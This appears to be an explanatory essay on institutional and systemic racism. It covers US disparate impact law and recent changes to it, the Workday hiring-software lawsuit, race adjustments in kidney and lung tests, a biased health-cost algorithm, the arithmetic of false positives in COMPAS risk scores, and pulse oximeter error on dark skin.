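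The commission complained that people used "institutional racism" too loosely, and proposed more specific terms. "Institutional racism" would mean racist or discriminatory processes, attitudes or behaviour within one organisation, and "systemic racism" would mean the same across connected organisations or society as a whole. "Structural racism" would mean the legacy of past racism that still shapes organisations. The commission would call a disparity "explained" if evidence traced it to something such as class, sex or geography, and "unexplained" if there was no conclusive evidence of its cause.

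Many people took the report as a denial. Doreen Lawrence, whose son Stephen's murder had led to the Macpherson inquiry, said it would set back the fight against racism by decades. The Runnymede Trust, a racial equality think tank, rejected its conclusions, and a United Nations working group on people of African descent accused it of distorting evidence and reviving racist stereotypes. The commissioners replied that the UN experts had misrepresented the report.

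Part of the commission's case was that minorities fare very differently from one another. Black African pupils do better on average in exams at 16 than Black Caribbean pupils, though a teacher prejudiced against Black children would presumably mistreat both. This is good evidence that teachers' prejudice is not the whole explanation. But prejudice may still have an effect, since a group whose parents have more education may do well in spite of it.

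The commission was right to distinguish disparities with a known cause from those without one, but its categories overlap. Suppose one group has worse health because it is poorer, and it is poorer because employers shut out its members' grandparents. The disparity is then "explained" by class, but it also fits the commission's own definition of structural racism. A reader who sees only the "explained" label will probably conclude that racism had nothing to do with it.

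### When the word changes the remedy

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Blum and Haslanger could agree on every fact about the second list and both vote to repeal it, even if Blum called it a racial injustice and Haslanger called it racism. Matthew says that a seniority rule may be worth replacing even if it is not racist. In 2023 a review by Louise Casey found the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, accepted the findings and promised reform, but would not use the term because he thought it ambiguous and politicised. Because he rejected the term, his critics suspected he would not carry out the reforms, a suspicion they can check against what the force does.

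The argument about causes affects what to do. Miles and his co-author Malcolm Brown, quoted in Williams's *Surveying the Battlefield* (2008), point out that intended and unintended disadvantage call for different remedies. Training clerks to examine their attitudes would do nothing about either voting list, because even an unprejudiced clerk has to strike off the forger. Rewriting the list would help, though legislators who want to keep Black people from voting may find another rule with the same effect. Courts have their own tests of what a legislature intended and need not follow any philosopher's definition.

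Williams discusses prosecutors who remove Black jurors from the trials of Black defendants simply because they want to win. The philosopher David Theo Goldberg calls this racist even if the prosecutors have no prejudice. Williams doubts that they can be so innocent, because they know that the system can treat Black defendants unjustly and are removing the people most likely to object. Whoever is right, a judge can stop the prosecutors, because treating jurors differently by race is direct discrimination.

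The disagreement matters most when nobody yet knows why a gap exists. Calling every gap racism may lead people to choose a remedy before finding the cause, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave a harmful rule in place for years. Loury's presumption allows a legislature to act sooner where a mistake would do little harm. For example, it could restore the vote to people who have finished their sentences without first settling why Black residents have more convictions. The cause matters more when changing how the police make arrests, because a reform aimed at prejudiced officers will achieve little if the gap comes from which streets their commanders tell them to patrol.

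## Does the law forbid racial harm that nobody intended?

A court may also face a racial gap whose cause nobody has established. American law treats such gaps in two ways. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race on purpose, but some statutes go further, above all Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Under Title VII, a neutral rule can be unlawful because it has a *disparate impact*, meaning that it harms one racial group more without good reason. Since April 2025, the federal government has been trying to turn the disparate impact test into a way of detecting hidden intent.

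### Griggs and Davis

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The justices left in place the lower courts' finding that the company had not meant to discriminate, but held that Title VII also covers "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that Congress cared about the consequences of a requirement as well as the motive for it. An employer could keep a requirement that shut out Black workers only if it was related to the job.

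Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court declined to read the same rule into the Constitution. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had challenged a written test of vocabulary and reading, which they failed about four times as often as white applicants. They relied on the Constitution because Title VII did not yet cover the force when the case began. The Court upheld the test. Justice Byron White feared that a constitutional effects test would endanger many tax, welfare and licensing laws, since any law that burdens the poor more than the rich also tends to burden Black Americans more than white ones.

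The Court explained what it meant by purpose in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans first claim on many state jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. The legislators must have known what this would do to women. The Court said that knowing was not enough, and that purpose meant choosing the policy at least partly "because of" the harm, not merely "in spite of" it.

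This is narrower than Garcia's account of racism, which also covers people who care too little about what happens to a race. The second state's imaginary voting list would easily survive a constitutional challenge, even if its legislators had known for decades who it kept from voting.

### How a disparate impact claim works

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most people in the cannery jobs were not white, while most people in the other jobs were. The Court held that this comparison proved nothing by itself, because the workers had to identify the practice that caused the gap. It also left them with the burden of persuading the court that the practice had no business justification. Congress thought this second ruling went too far and reversed it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A claim now has three steps:

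1. The workers must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Suppose a warehouse company chooses its supervisors by a written test, and 120 of 200 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants pass.

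white pass rate: 120 ÷ 200 = 60%

Black pass rate: 30 ÷ 100 = 30%

ratio: 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio of pass rates below four-fifths as evidence of disparate impact. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. If race had nothing to do with passing, about 50 of the 150 people who passed would be expected to be Black. Only 30 were, and chance would seldom produce a difference of more than eight.

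The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide. If six of ten white applicants and two of five Black applicants pass, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.67, which fails the rule, but one more Black applicant passing would have made the rates equal. If 5,000 of 10,000 white applicants and 4,500 of 10,000 Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the rule, but chance would almost never produce that gap.

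The company now has to defend its test. Suppose it tries the test on its current supervisors and finds that 80% of those who pass are good at the job, compared with 50% of those who fail, so the test is plainly related to the work. But the workers may know of a half-day trial in the warehouse that predicts performance just as well, costs the same, and would pass 55% of white and 45% of Black applicants, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.82. If the company refuses to switch to the trial, it loses the case.

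If no less discriminatory alternative would meet its needs, a company may keep a job-related hiring test, even if Black applicants do worse only because they went to worse schools. Disparate impact law therefore does not treat a racial gap as proof of racism, and it leaves alone much of what Bohren and colleagues call systemic discrimination. It covers only the part that an employer passes on for no good reason. Workers who prove only disparate impact can get the job, back pay and a change in the rule, but not the damages for distress or punitive damages that victims of intentional discrimination can win.

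### New Haven's firefighters

Critics of effects tests say that an employer who fears a lawsuit will start hiring by race. Their best example is New Haven, Connecticut, which gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant in 2003. Among white candidates, 25 of 43 passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates, so the Black pass rate was 54% of the white rate. The ten highest scorers were all white. The city expected Black firefighters to sue, so it threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well on the exam sued over that decision.

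In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had sued. It held that discarding the test results because of the race of the people who passed was discrimination, which an employer can justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for himself, thought the Court had only postponed the harder question of whether disparate impact law was constitutional.

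In April 2025, President Donald Trump took up this complaint in Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority. According to the order, as quoted by the Justice Department, such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ. This overstates the law, because the warehouse company could rebut the presumption with a decent study of its test. The complaint is more justified for small employers, who may not be able to afford such a study.

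The order also called for repealing effects rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules (*Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations*, National Law Review, 2025). The Transportation, Education and Health departments and the Federal Trade Commission have also rescinded effects rules. Repeal matters more under Title VI than it would under Title VII because Congress never wrote an effects test into Title VI. The Supreme Court also held in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce an agency's effects test, so nobody else can enforce the rule once the agency drops it.

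### Louisiana v. Callais

In 1980 the Supreme Court read Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act as a ban on intentional discrimination only. In 1982 Congress rewrote the section to forbid any practice that "results in" people losing an equal chance to vote because of race. Courts then sometimes required states to draw districts in which minority voters were a majority. To get one, voters had to show that their group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members voted alike, and that white voters usually voted together to defeat the group's preferred candidates.

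Louisiana has six seats in the House of Representatives. After the 2020 census it drew one district with a Black majority, and Black voters sued for a second. The legislature eventually drew one that ran about 250 miles, from Baton Rouge to Shreveport. A group of self-described "non-Black" voters then challenged the new map because it sorted people by race.

On 29 April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court struck down that map. Justice Samuel Alito began his opinion by writing that Section 2 was meant to enforce the Constitution, not "collide with it". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), he reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination, so a law that enforces it must also focus on intentional discrimination. A state now breaks Section 2 only if the evidence supports "a strong inference" that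 it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

Alito denied that voters must prove intent. He described a state that uses software to draw maps by its own criteria, keeps getting maps with majority-minority districts, and rejects them without a valid reason. From that, a court could infer a racial motive without asking what any legislator was thinking.

Voters who challenge a district map must now offer an alternative, drawn without using race, that achieves all the state's lawful aims. Those aims include protecting incumbents and winning seats for the majority party, because the Supreme Court decided in 2019 that federal judges cannot stop partisan gerrymandering. Voters must also show that party loyalty does not explain why Black and white residents vote differently. Finally, they must show that discrimination is happening now, since past discrimination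 counts for little.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that proving such a motive is "nearly impossible" and that the majority had left Section 2 with no effect. She argued that unless there is "smoking-gun" evidence against a state, it only has to say that it drew the map for partisan reasons. She may be right. In Louisiana, Black voters mostly vote for Democrats, so if the state aims to elect five Republicans, any map that adds a second district where Black voters can elect their candidate will probably fail to achieve that aim. The challengers then lose before they reach the question of race.

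Alito was worried about the reverse problem. Where party and race overlap so closely, Democrats could use Section 2 to win seats that no law entitles them to. Both sides are right that the two motives are hard to separate. The ruling makes Section 2 plaintiffs lose when nobody can separate them, which is an odd choice under a law that Congress deliberately rewrote to cover results. Some states have since dismantled majority-minority districts or considered doing so.

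### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

Six weeks later the government applied the same reasoning to jobs. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, had asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether disparate impact was constitutional as her agency applied it. The office concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that it was not.

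Its lawyers argue that the government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that can lose a lawsuit over effects alone has a reason to watch its racial numbers and adjust them. They say the 1978 guidelines strengthen that incentive by making tests laborious to defend. Depending on the kind of study, an employer has to document between 19 and 34 "essential" points. They conclude that disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way to "smoke out," in Scalia's phrase, practices that are probably intentional discrimination.

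The lawyers would change each step of a claim:

- Workers must show from the start, with specific facts, that the practice itself caused the gap.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Courts should presume that common requirements, such as aptitude tests, background checks and high school diplomas, are related to the job.
- Workers must prove that their alternative is equally effective, and they lose if its cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate.

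Under this reading, the warehouse company would win without studying its test. The workers' alternative, a half-day trial, would also fail if it cost noticeably more than the written test.

Duke Power would probably have won too, at least over its diploma rule, because its reasons for the rule were plausible, even though it never checked them. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The plant's history supports that claim, but the justices did not base their decision on it.

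The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a reply that a group of former EEOC leaders published on 1 July. The two sides first disagree about the wording of Title VII. The government stresses that the statute forbids discrimination "because of" race, which it takes to mean motive. The former leaders point to a clause that, since 1964, has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. That clause contains both phrases, so the wording alone does not settle the matter. The 1991 amendment is much stronger evidence that Title VII covers unintended harm, because Congress used it to set out a procedure for proving disparate impact that does not depend on intent.

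The 1991 Act also counts against the government's version of the steps. Congress said it was restoring the ideas of "business necessity" and job-relatedness from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. It told courts to judge alternative practices by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that ruling. The Office of Legal Counsel still relies on *Wards Cove* when it says that an alternative must match the employer's practice in cost. The Office can also cite a 1988 opinion that used the same words, but only four justices joined that part.

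The former leaders add that the government gives no evidence that employers hire by race to avoid these lawsuits. New Haven did something similar, but one city is weak evidence about employers in general, and *Ricci* has since made the tactic legally risky. Racially balanced final numbers do not even protect an employer in court. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones overall, but the Supreme Court still let Black employees sue over the written test that had eliminated them.

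The government has a stronger argument about the guidelines than about the statute. Under the guidelines, federal agencies will usually not examine each stage of hiring if the process as a whole has no disparate impact. An employer who wants to avoid EEOC scrutiny could be tempted to keep a bad test and offset its racial disparity at a later stage. That is a reason to rewrite the provision, but it does not show that the Constitution requires courts to presume every diploma rule is useful.

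The opinion also treats even a race-neutral measure as intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance of its staff. Yet it keeps the third step, under which an employer is liable for refusing a workers' alternative that would produce a smaller racial gap. An employer could therefore be accused of discrimination whether it switches to the warehouse trial to reduce the gap or refuses to switch.

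Britain and the European Union have had an effects test for decades, called *indirect discrimination*. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people of one race at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". This is much stricter than asking whether the rule is reasonable. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of their white colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they had to show that the test produced the gap, but not why, and Lady Hale wrote that there was no shame in an employer having to justify a rule. EU law has a similar test. In 2015 the EU's highest court held that even a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain about a Bulgarian electricity company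 that had hung its meters at least six metres up in the shopkeeper's mostly Roma district, and under two metres up elsewhere.

### Where the EEOC's rules stand

The EEOC has acted on the opinion in stages. On 29 June 2026 it voted to withdraw its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026) reports that this took effect on 6 July. On 28 October, according to the EEOC, it also withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect. That guidance had warned employers that rejecting everyone with a record could have a disparate impact. Withdrawing it leaves Black men with convictions less protected and does nothing for Black men whom employers wrongly suspect of having a conviction.

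Withdrawing the 1978 guidelines is taking longer. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the agency has split the withdrawal into two rules. One would remove the instructions on how to judge and defend a test, and the other would remove the duty to keep records of applicants' race and sex. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the agency's timetable projected a final version of the first rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

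The guidelines remain in force until a final rule takes effect, but the federal government's personnel office stopped using them on 31 July, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports. On 24 June, the White House office that approves federal paperwork requirements renewed the record-keeping duty until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). If the EEOC does abolish the duty, workers will find the first step of a claim much harder, because nobody can compare pass rates that an employer never recorded.

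### What survives, and Mobley v. Workday

None of this changes Title VII. Only Congress can repeal the 1991 amendment, and courts do not have to follow an opinion from the Justice Department. Workers can still sue their employers, and states can enforce their own laws. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring if the effect is discriminatory, and from using zip codes as a proxy for race. But workers have lost the federal government's support, which matters because disparate impact claims need costly statistics and pay little.

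The best-known private case on automated hiring began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, and none hired him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the companies, claiming its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

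In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to exclude anyone. She let his disparate impact claims continue, so his case survived only because the law also has an effects test. In her view, Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had handed it the job of sorting and rejecting applicants, which their own staff would once have done.

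In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. That claim rests on a separate age discrimination statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion. The government's theory would affect Mobley's race claim only if a court adopted it.

Mobley still has to show that a particular practice caused the harm, which is difficult when software combines hundreds of details about an applicant into one score. Congress partly anticipated this problem in 1991 by allowing courts to treat a decision process as a single practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The employer or its agent must then show that the process is related to the job.

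Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before Lucas, thinks that requirement suits software well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she warns that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. An employer in that position would struggle to defend itself under *Griggs*, but under the June opinion it could probably succeed by saying that the software was meant to find good workers.

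## Do formulas and scoring systems pass on their makers' bias?

Unlike Workday's screening software, the formulas that American doctors used to estimate kidney function were simple. They used only a blood test result and the patient's age, sex and race. Anyone could look them up in a medical journal, yet they delayed care for Black patients for more than twenty years.

### The kidney multiplier

Doctors judge kidneys by how fast they filter blood. A rate below 60 millilitres a minute for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, and an American patient whose rate has fallen to 20 can start building up waiting time for a transplant. Measuring the rate directly takes a continuous infusion and carefully timed samples, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle and builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The estimate is rough, partly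 because muscular people have more creatinine even when their kidneys are healthy.

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces how race entered the calculation. In 1999 researchers derived a formula from data on 1,628 patients in a trial of low-protein diets. Staff had classified the patients by looking at their skin, and the researchers counted Hispanic and Asian patients as white. Black patients had more creatinine, on average, than white patients of the same age and sex whose kidneys worked equally well, so the researchers multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.21. They pointed to earlier studies in which Black people had more muscle, but those studies used convenience samples and unvalidated methods of measuring muscle. A 2009 formula based on more patients lowered the multiplier to 1.159.

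Nothing suggests that these researchers wished Black patients harm. An older formula was based on 249 Canadian men whose race was not reported, and some doctors thought the 1999 formula was fairer because it at least included Black patients. Of the five sources of bias, an untested assumption fits best, because the researchers assumed that an average difference among some American patients would hold for Black people in general. When others tested the multiplier on patients in Africa and people of African descent in Europe, it made the estimates worse. The multiplier was also direct discrimination, because two patients with the same blood test result, age and sex got different estimates based on race.

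The formula spread through laboratory software. According to Paul Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, more than 65% of North American laboratories used the 1999 version. Their computers ran it automatically, and many printed one result for Black patients and another for everyone else, so doctors who had never read the original paper only had to choose between them.

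Suppose that a patient's estimate before any adjustment is 18. The 2009 multiplier changes what happens next:

patient who is not Black: 18, so waiting time starts

Black patient: 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so it does not

A Black patient's unadjusted estimate of kidney function had to fall to 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159) before the adjusted one reached 20. If the unadjusted estimate fell by 2 units a year, she would start waiting for a transplant about 16 months later than a non-Black patient with the same blood tests, or about 21 months later under the 1999 multiplier. Time on the list largely determines who gets the next kidney, and the wait averages three to five years.

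### Was the multiplier right?

If Black patients' kidneys worked better than their creatinine suggested, the delay was appropriate for their actual health. Paul Williams, a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, argues that their kidneys did work better. The researchers derived the multiplier from measurements, not from a theory about muscle, so he thinks it can be useful whether or not the theory is true.

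In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the multiplier. As *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes, it advised every laboratory in the country to adopt a new formula, published in 2021, that leaves out race. Williams compares the average errors of the two formulas, in millilitres a minute:

| | 2009 formula, with race | 2021 formula, without race |
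|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 3.7 too high | 3.6 too low |
| Other patients | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |

The average error for Black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction. The difference between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. Williams cites projections that, under the change, 434,000 more Black adults would be diagnosed with kidney disease and 5.51 million others would lose the diagnosis. He would prefer separate formulas for Black patients and everyone else.

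These figures are a serious objection to the idea that deleting race made the test accurate, but they are weaker support for putting race back. If muscle explains the extra creatinine, doctors could measure muscle. Williams himself cites a small French study in which muscle, measured by scans, accounted for almost all the difference in creatinine between Black and white patients. A racial multiplier makes the same adjustment for a frail old Black woman as for a Black weightlifter. Doctors could also use a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle. Mohottige and colleagues report that a formula using both creatinine and cystatin C estimated kidney function better than a formula using either one alone.

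Until laboratories adopt a better formula, the choice between the old and new ones also affects which patients are more likely to be referred late. The old formula put more of that risk on Black Americans, who are over three times as likely as white Americans to suffer kidney failure, while the new one puts more of it on other patients.

### Giving the time back

Changing the formula did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost under the old one. According to SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant patients, the US transplant network barred race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. From 5 January 2023, it also required hospitals to search the old records of their Black candidates. If a race-free formula would have given a candidate a kidney function score of 20 earlier, the hospital had to credit the lost time.

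Rohan Khazanchi, a doctor in Boston, and his colleagues compared transplant rates before and after this order among 181,314 candidates. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants in Black individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 people had received credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years each. The transplant rate for Black candidates immediately rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then fell by 0.1 a month, but the rate for everyone else fell too, and Black candidates kept their relative gain. HCPLive (2026) adds that transplants from living donors did not change significantly. This supports the view that the credit caused the rise, because a patient with a living donor does not need a place in the queue.

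The transplant rate for other candidates did not fall significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, one of Mohottige's co-authors, wrote in a commentary that this suggests the policy did not harm other races. But Black candidates made up 31% of the total, so with a fixed supply of kidneys, their gain would have lowered the rate for others by about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. The number of transplants was growing at the time, which may have hidden a loss of that size.

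The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney by the end of the study, and that fewer than one in three Black candidates got any credit. Some who got none had not known they were ill until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier tests. Others had been tested, but nobody could find the results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes one hospital where 274 Black patients were eligible. The hospital credited 109 of them and lacked the necessary records for 104.

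Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher, also found wide differences between hospitals. He told Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*, that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results available. A repair that relies on medical records will therefore miss many people who had the least medical care. It also cannot help those who never got onto a waiting list. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* notes that the old formulas also delayed referrals to kidney specialists.

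### Lung tests

Doctors have adjusted lung tests by race for much longer. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and its software compares the result with what is expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For Black patients, many machines lowered the expected figure by 10% to 15%. A patient who is expected to blow out 4 litres but manages 3.1 scores 78%, just under the 80% that doctors have often treated as the lower limit of normal. With a 15% adjustment, the expected figure falls to 3.4 litres and the same breath scores 91%.

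In *Breathing Race into the Machine* (2014), the historian Lundy Braun traces the practice of adjusting lung test results for race back to slavery. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Southern physician who defended slavery, reported that Black people's lungs held about a fifth less air and argued that forced labour was good for them. Modern adjustments come from later surveys, not from his figures, but doctors kept his habit of treating the difference as natural to a race. Poverty, dirty air and childhood illness can also leave people with smaller lungs. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 that doctors should not consider race when they interpret these tests. The change could also hurt some Black applicants, who may now fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting.

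### Spending in place of sickness

Removing race from a formula does not always remove the disparity. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that never used race. Hospitals and insurers relied on such programs to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as a nurse to coordinate their care. The developers used the future cost of each patient's treatment as a measure of how much help the patient would need.

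Sick people generally cost more to treat, so predicted cost seems a reasonable way to measure medical need. But Black patients had less access to care, so their treatment had cost less than that of equally sick white patients. Suppose two people both have diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists and costs $9,000 a year, while the other cannot get time off work, rarely sees a doctor and costs $4,000. A program that gives extra help to the patients with the highest predicted costs will choose the first, even if it predicts both bills correctly.

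Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They made up 17.7% of the patients the program selected for help, and would have made up 46.5% if it had treated equally sick people alike. The developers could not have found this by checking the predicted costs, because the program predicted costs equally well for both races.

Obermeyer's team took the finding to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target. The target they tried, which combined predicted costs with the predicted number of chronic conditions, cut the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure. Bohren and colleagues' fair employer could equalise applicants' chances only by treating people with the same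 record differently by race. The manufacturer did not have to do that, because medical records contained a better measure of need.

The better measure counts a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who seldom see a doctor will still look healthier than they are. The measure therefore probably leaves some bias that the researchers could not see.

It is also unclear how common the original mistake was. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the 2019 finding came from one program at one medical centre, and that its authors said it might not apply elsewhere. In 2020, Congress asked for a federal review of race-based health algorithms. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) offers developers a way to check for themselves. Using the records of 1,024 patients, 3%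 of those available, its method compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets and identified the least biased, though it can only compare targets for which there are recorded data.

### Risk scores and false alarms

American judges often consult scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The best known is COMPAS, which a company then called Northpointe sold to courts. Lam (2024) notes in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* that the study of fair algorithms has drawn much more attention since the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias in 2016.

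ProPublica's reporters followed thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not rearrested within two years, the COMPAS risk score had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a rating meant much the same for both races. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones.

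Both sets of figures are correct, and they are compatible because the police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones. Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants of each race, and 60% of those rated high and 20% of those rated low are rearrested, whatever their race.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high, arrested again | 450 | 300 |
| Rated high, not arrested again | 300 | 200 |
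| Rated low, arrested again | 50 | 100 |
| Rated low, not arrested again | 200 | 400 |
| All arrested again | 500 (50%) | 400 (40%) |
| False-positive rate | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% | 200 ÷ 600 = 33% |

The false-positive rate is the share rated high among people who were not arrested again. It is much higher for Black defendants here, although a given rating corresponds to exactly the same chance of rearrest for both races.

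This is not a quirk of the numbers. Call the share of a group arrested again *p*. Let *v* be the share of people rated high who are arrested again, and *t* the share of people arrested again whom the score had rated high. In a group of *N* people, the score correctly rates *t* × *p* × *N* as high. For each of them it also wrongly rates (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* others as high. Dividing these mistakes by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who are not arrested again gives:

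false-positive rate = *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If a score is equally accurate for both groups, meaning that *v* and *t* are the same, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher false-positive rate. If the groups' re-arrest rates are 50% and 40%, the first group's false-positive rate is one and a half times the second's. The rates can be equal only if the score never wrongly rates anyone high or is less accurate for one of the groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published this relationship in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result in 2016 for scores with many levels.

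To equalise the false-positive rates in the table, a court would have to treat 333 of the 750 Black defendants rated high as if they were rated low. About 200 of those 333 would be arrested again. This would be direct discrimination, because White defendants with the same rating would still be treated as high risk. So the gap in false-positive rates does not prove that the designers of COMPAS were prejudiced or careless, and no choice of inputs would have let them satisfy both tests.

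### Do arrests measure crime or policing?

The arithmetic does not show why the re-arrest rates differ. Suppose that half of each group commits another offence, and that the police arrest all the Black offenders but only four in five of the white ones. The records would again show re-arrest rates of 50% and 40%, and a score built from them would rate Black defendants as riskier even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Checking the score against later arrests would not expose the error, because those arrests would be skewed in the same way. Arrests would then be a poor measure of crime, much as spending was a poor measure of sickness.

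How closely arrests track behaviour depends on the crime. Surveys find that Black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but the American Civil Liberties Union calculated in 2013 that police arrested Black people for possessing it at 3.73 times the rate for white people. Arrests for violence seem to track behaviour more closely. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics found that Black people's share of arrests for serious non-fatal violence in 2018 was close to their share of the attackers whom victims described in a national survey.

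A score that predicts arrests for violence therefore has a sounder basis than one that predicts any arrest, although violent re-arrests are rarer and so harder to predict. Even accurate records would not settle whether using them is fair, because if earlier discrimination in schools or hiring has pushed more people into crime, an accurate score passes on systemic discrimination. Lam argues that people who think the data are sound tend to favour a score that ignores race, while those who think the data carry past discrimination want a correction for it. The evidence on marijuana and violence suggests that the same person could reasonably want a correction in some scores and not in others.

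### Pulse oximeters

A device can also be built on an untested assumption. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining two colours of light through a finger and measuring how much gets through, but dark skin absorbs some of that light too. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, researchers first reported nearly 40 years ago that the devices performed worse on darker skin.

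*The Silent Saboteur* summarises an American hospital study of patients whose oxygen readings were 92% to 96%, which seem fairly safe. Blood samples showed that the true level was dangerously low, under 88%, in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models that England's National Health Service had given to Covid patients to use at home. They compared readings from 903 intensive care patients with blood samples. They measured each patient's skin tone with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies had relied on recorded race. Readings for dark skin were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher than for light skin.

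Small errors matter near a cut-off, as they did with the kidney multiplier. The health service told home users to seek medical help at 94% or below. When a patient's true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the devices still showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the model. Home users are less ill than patients on ventilators, so their figures may differ.

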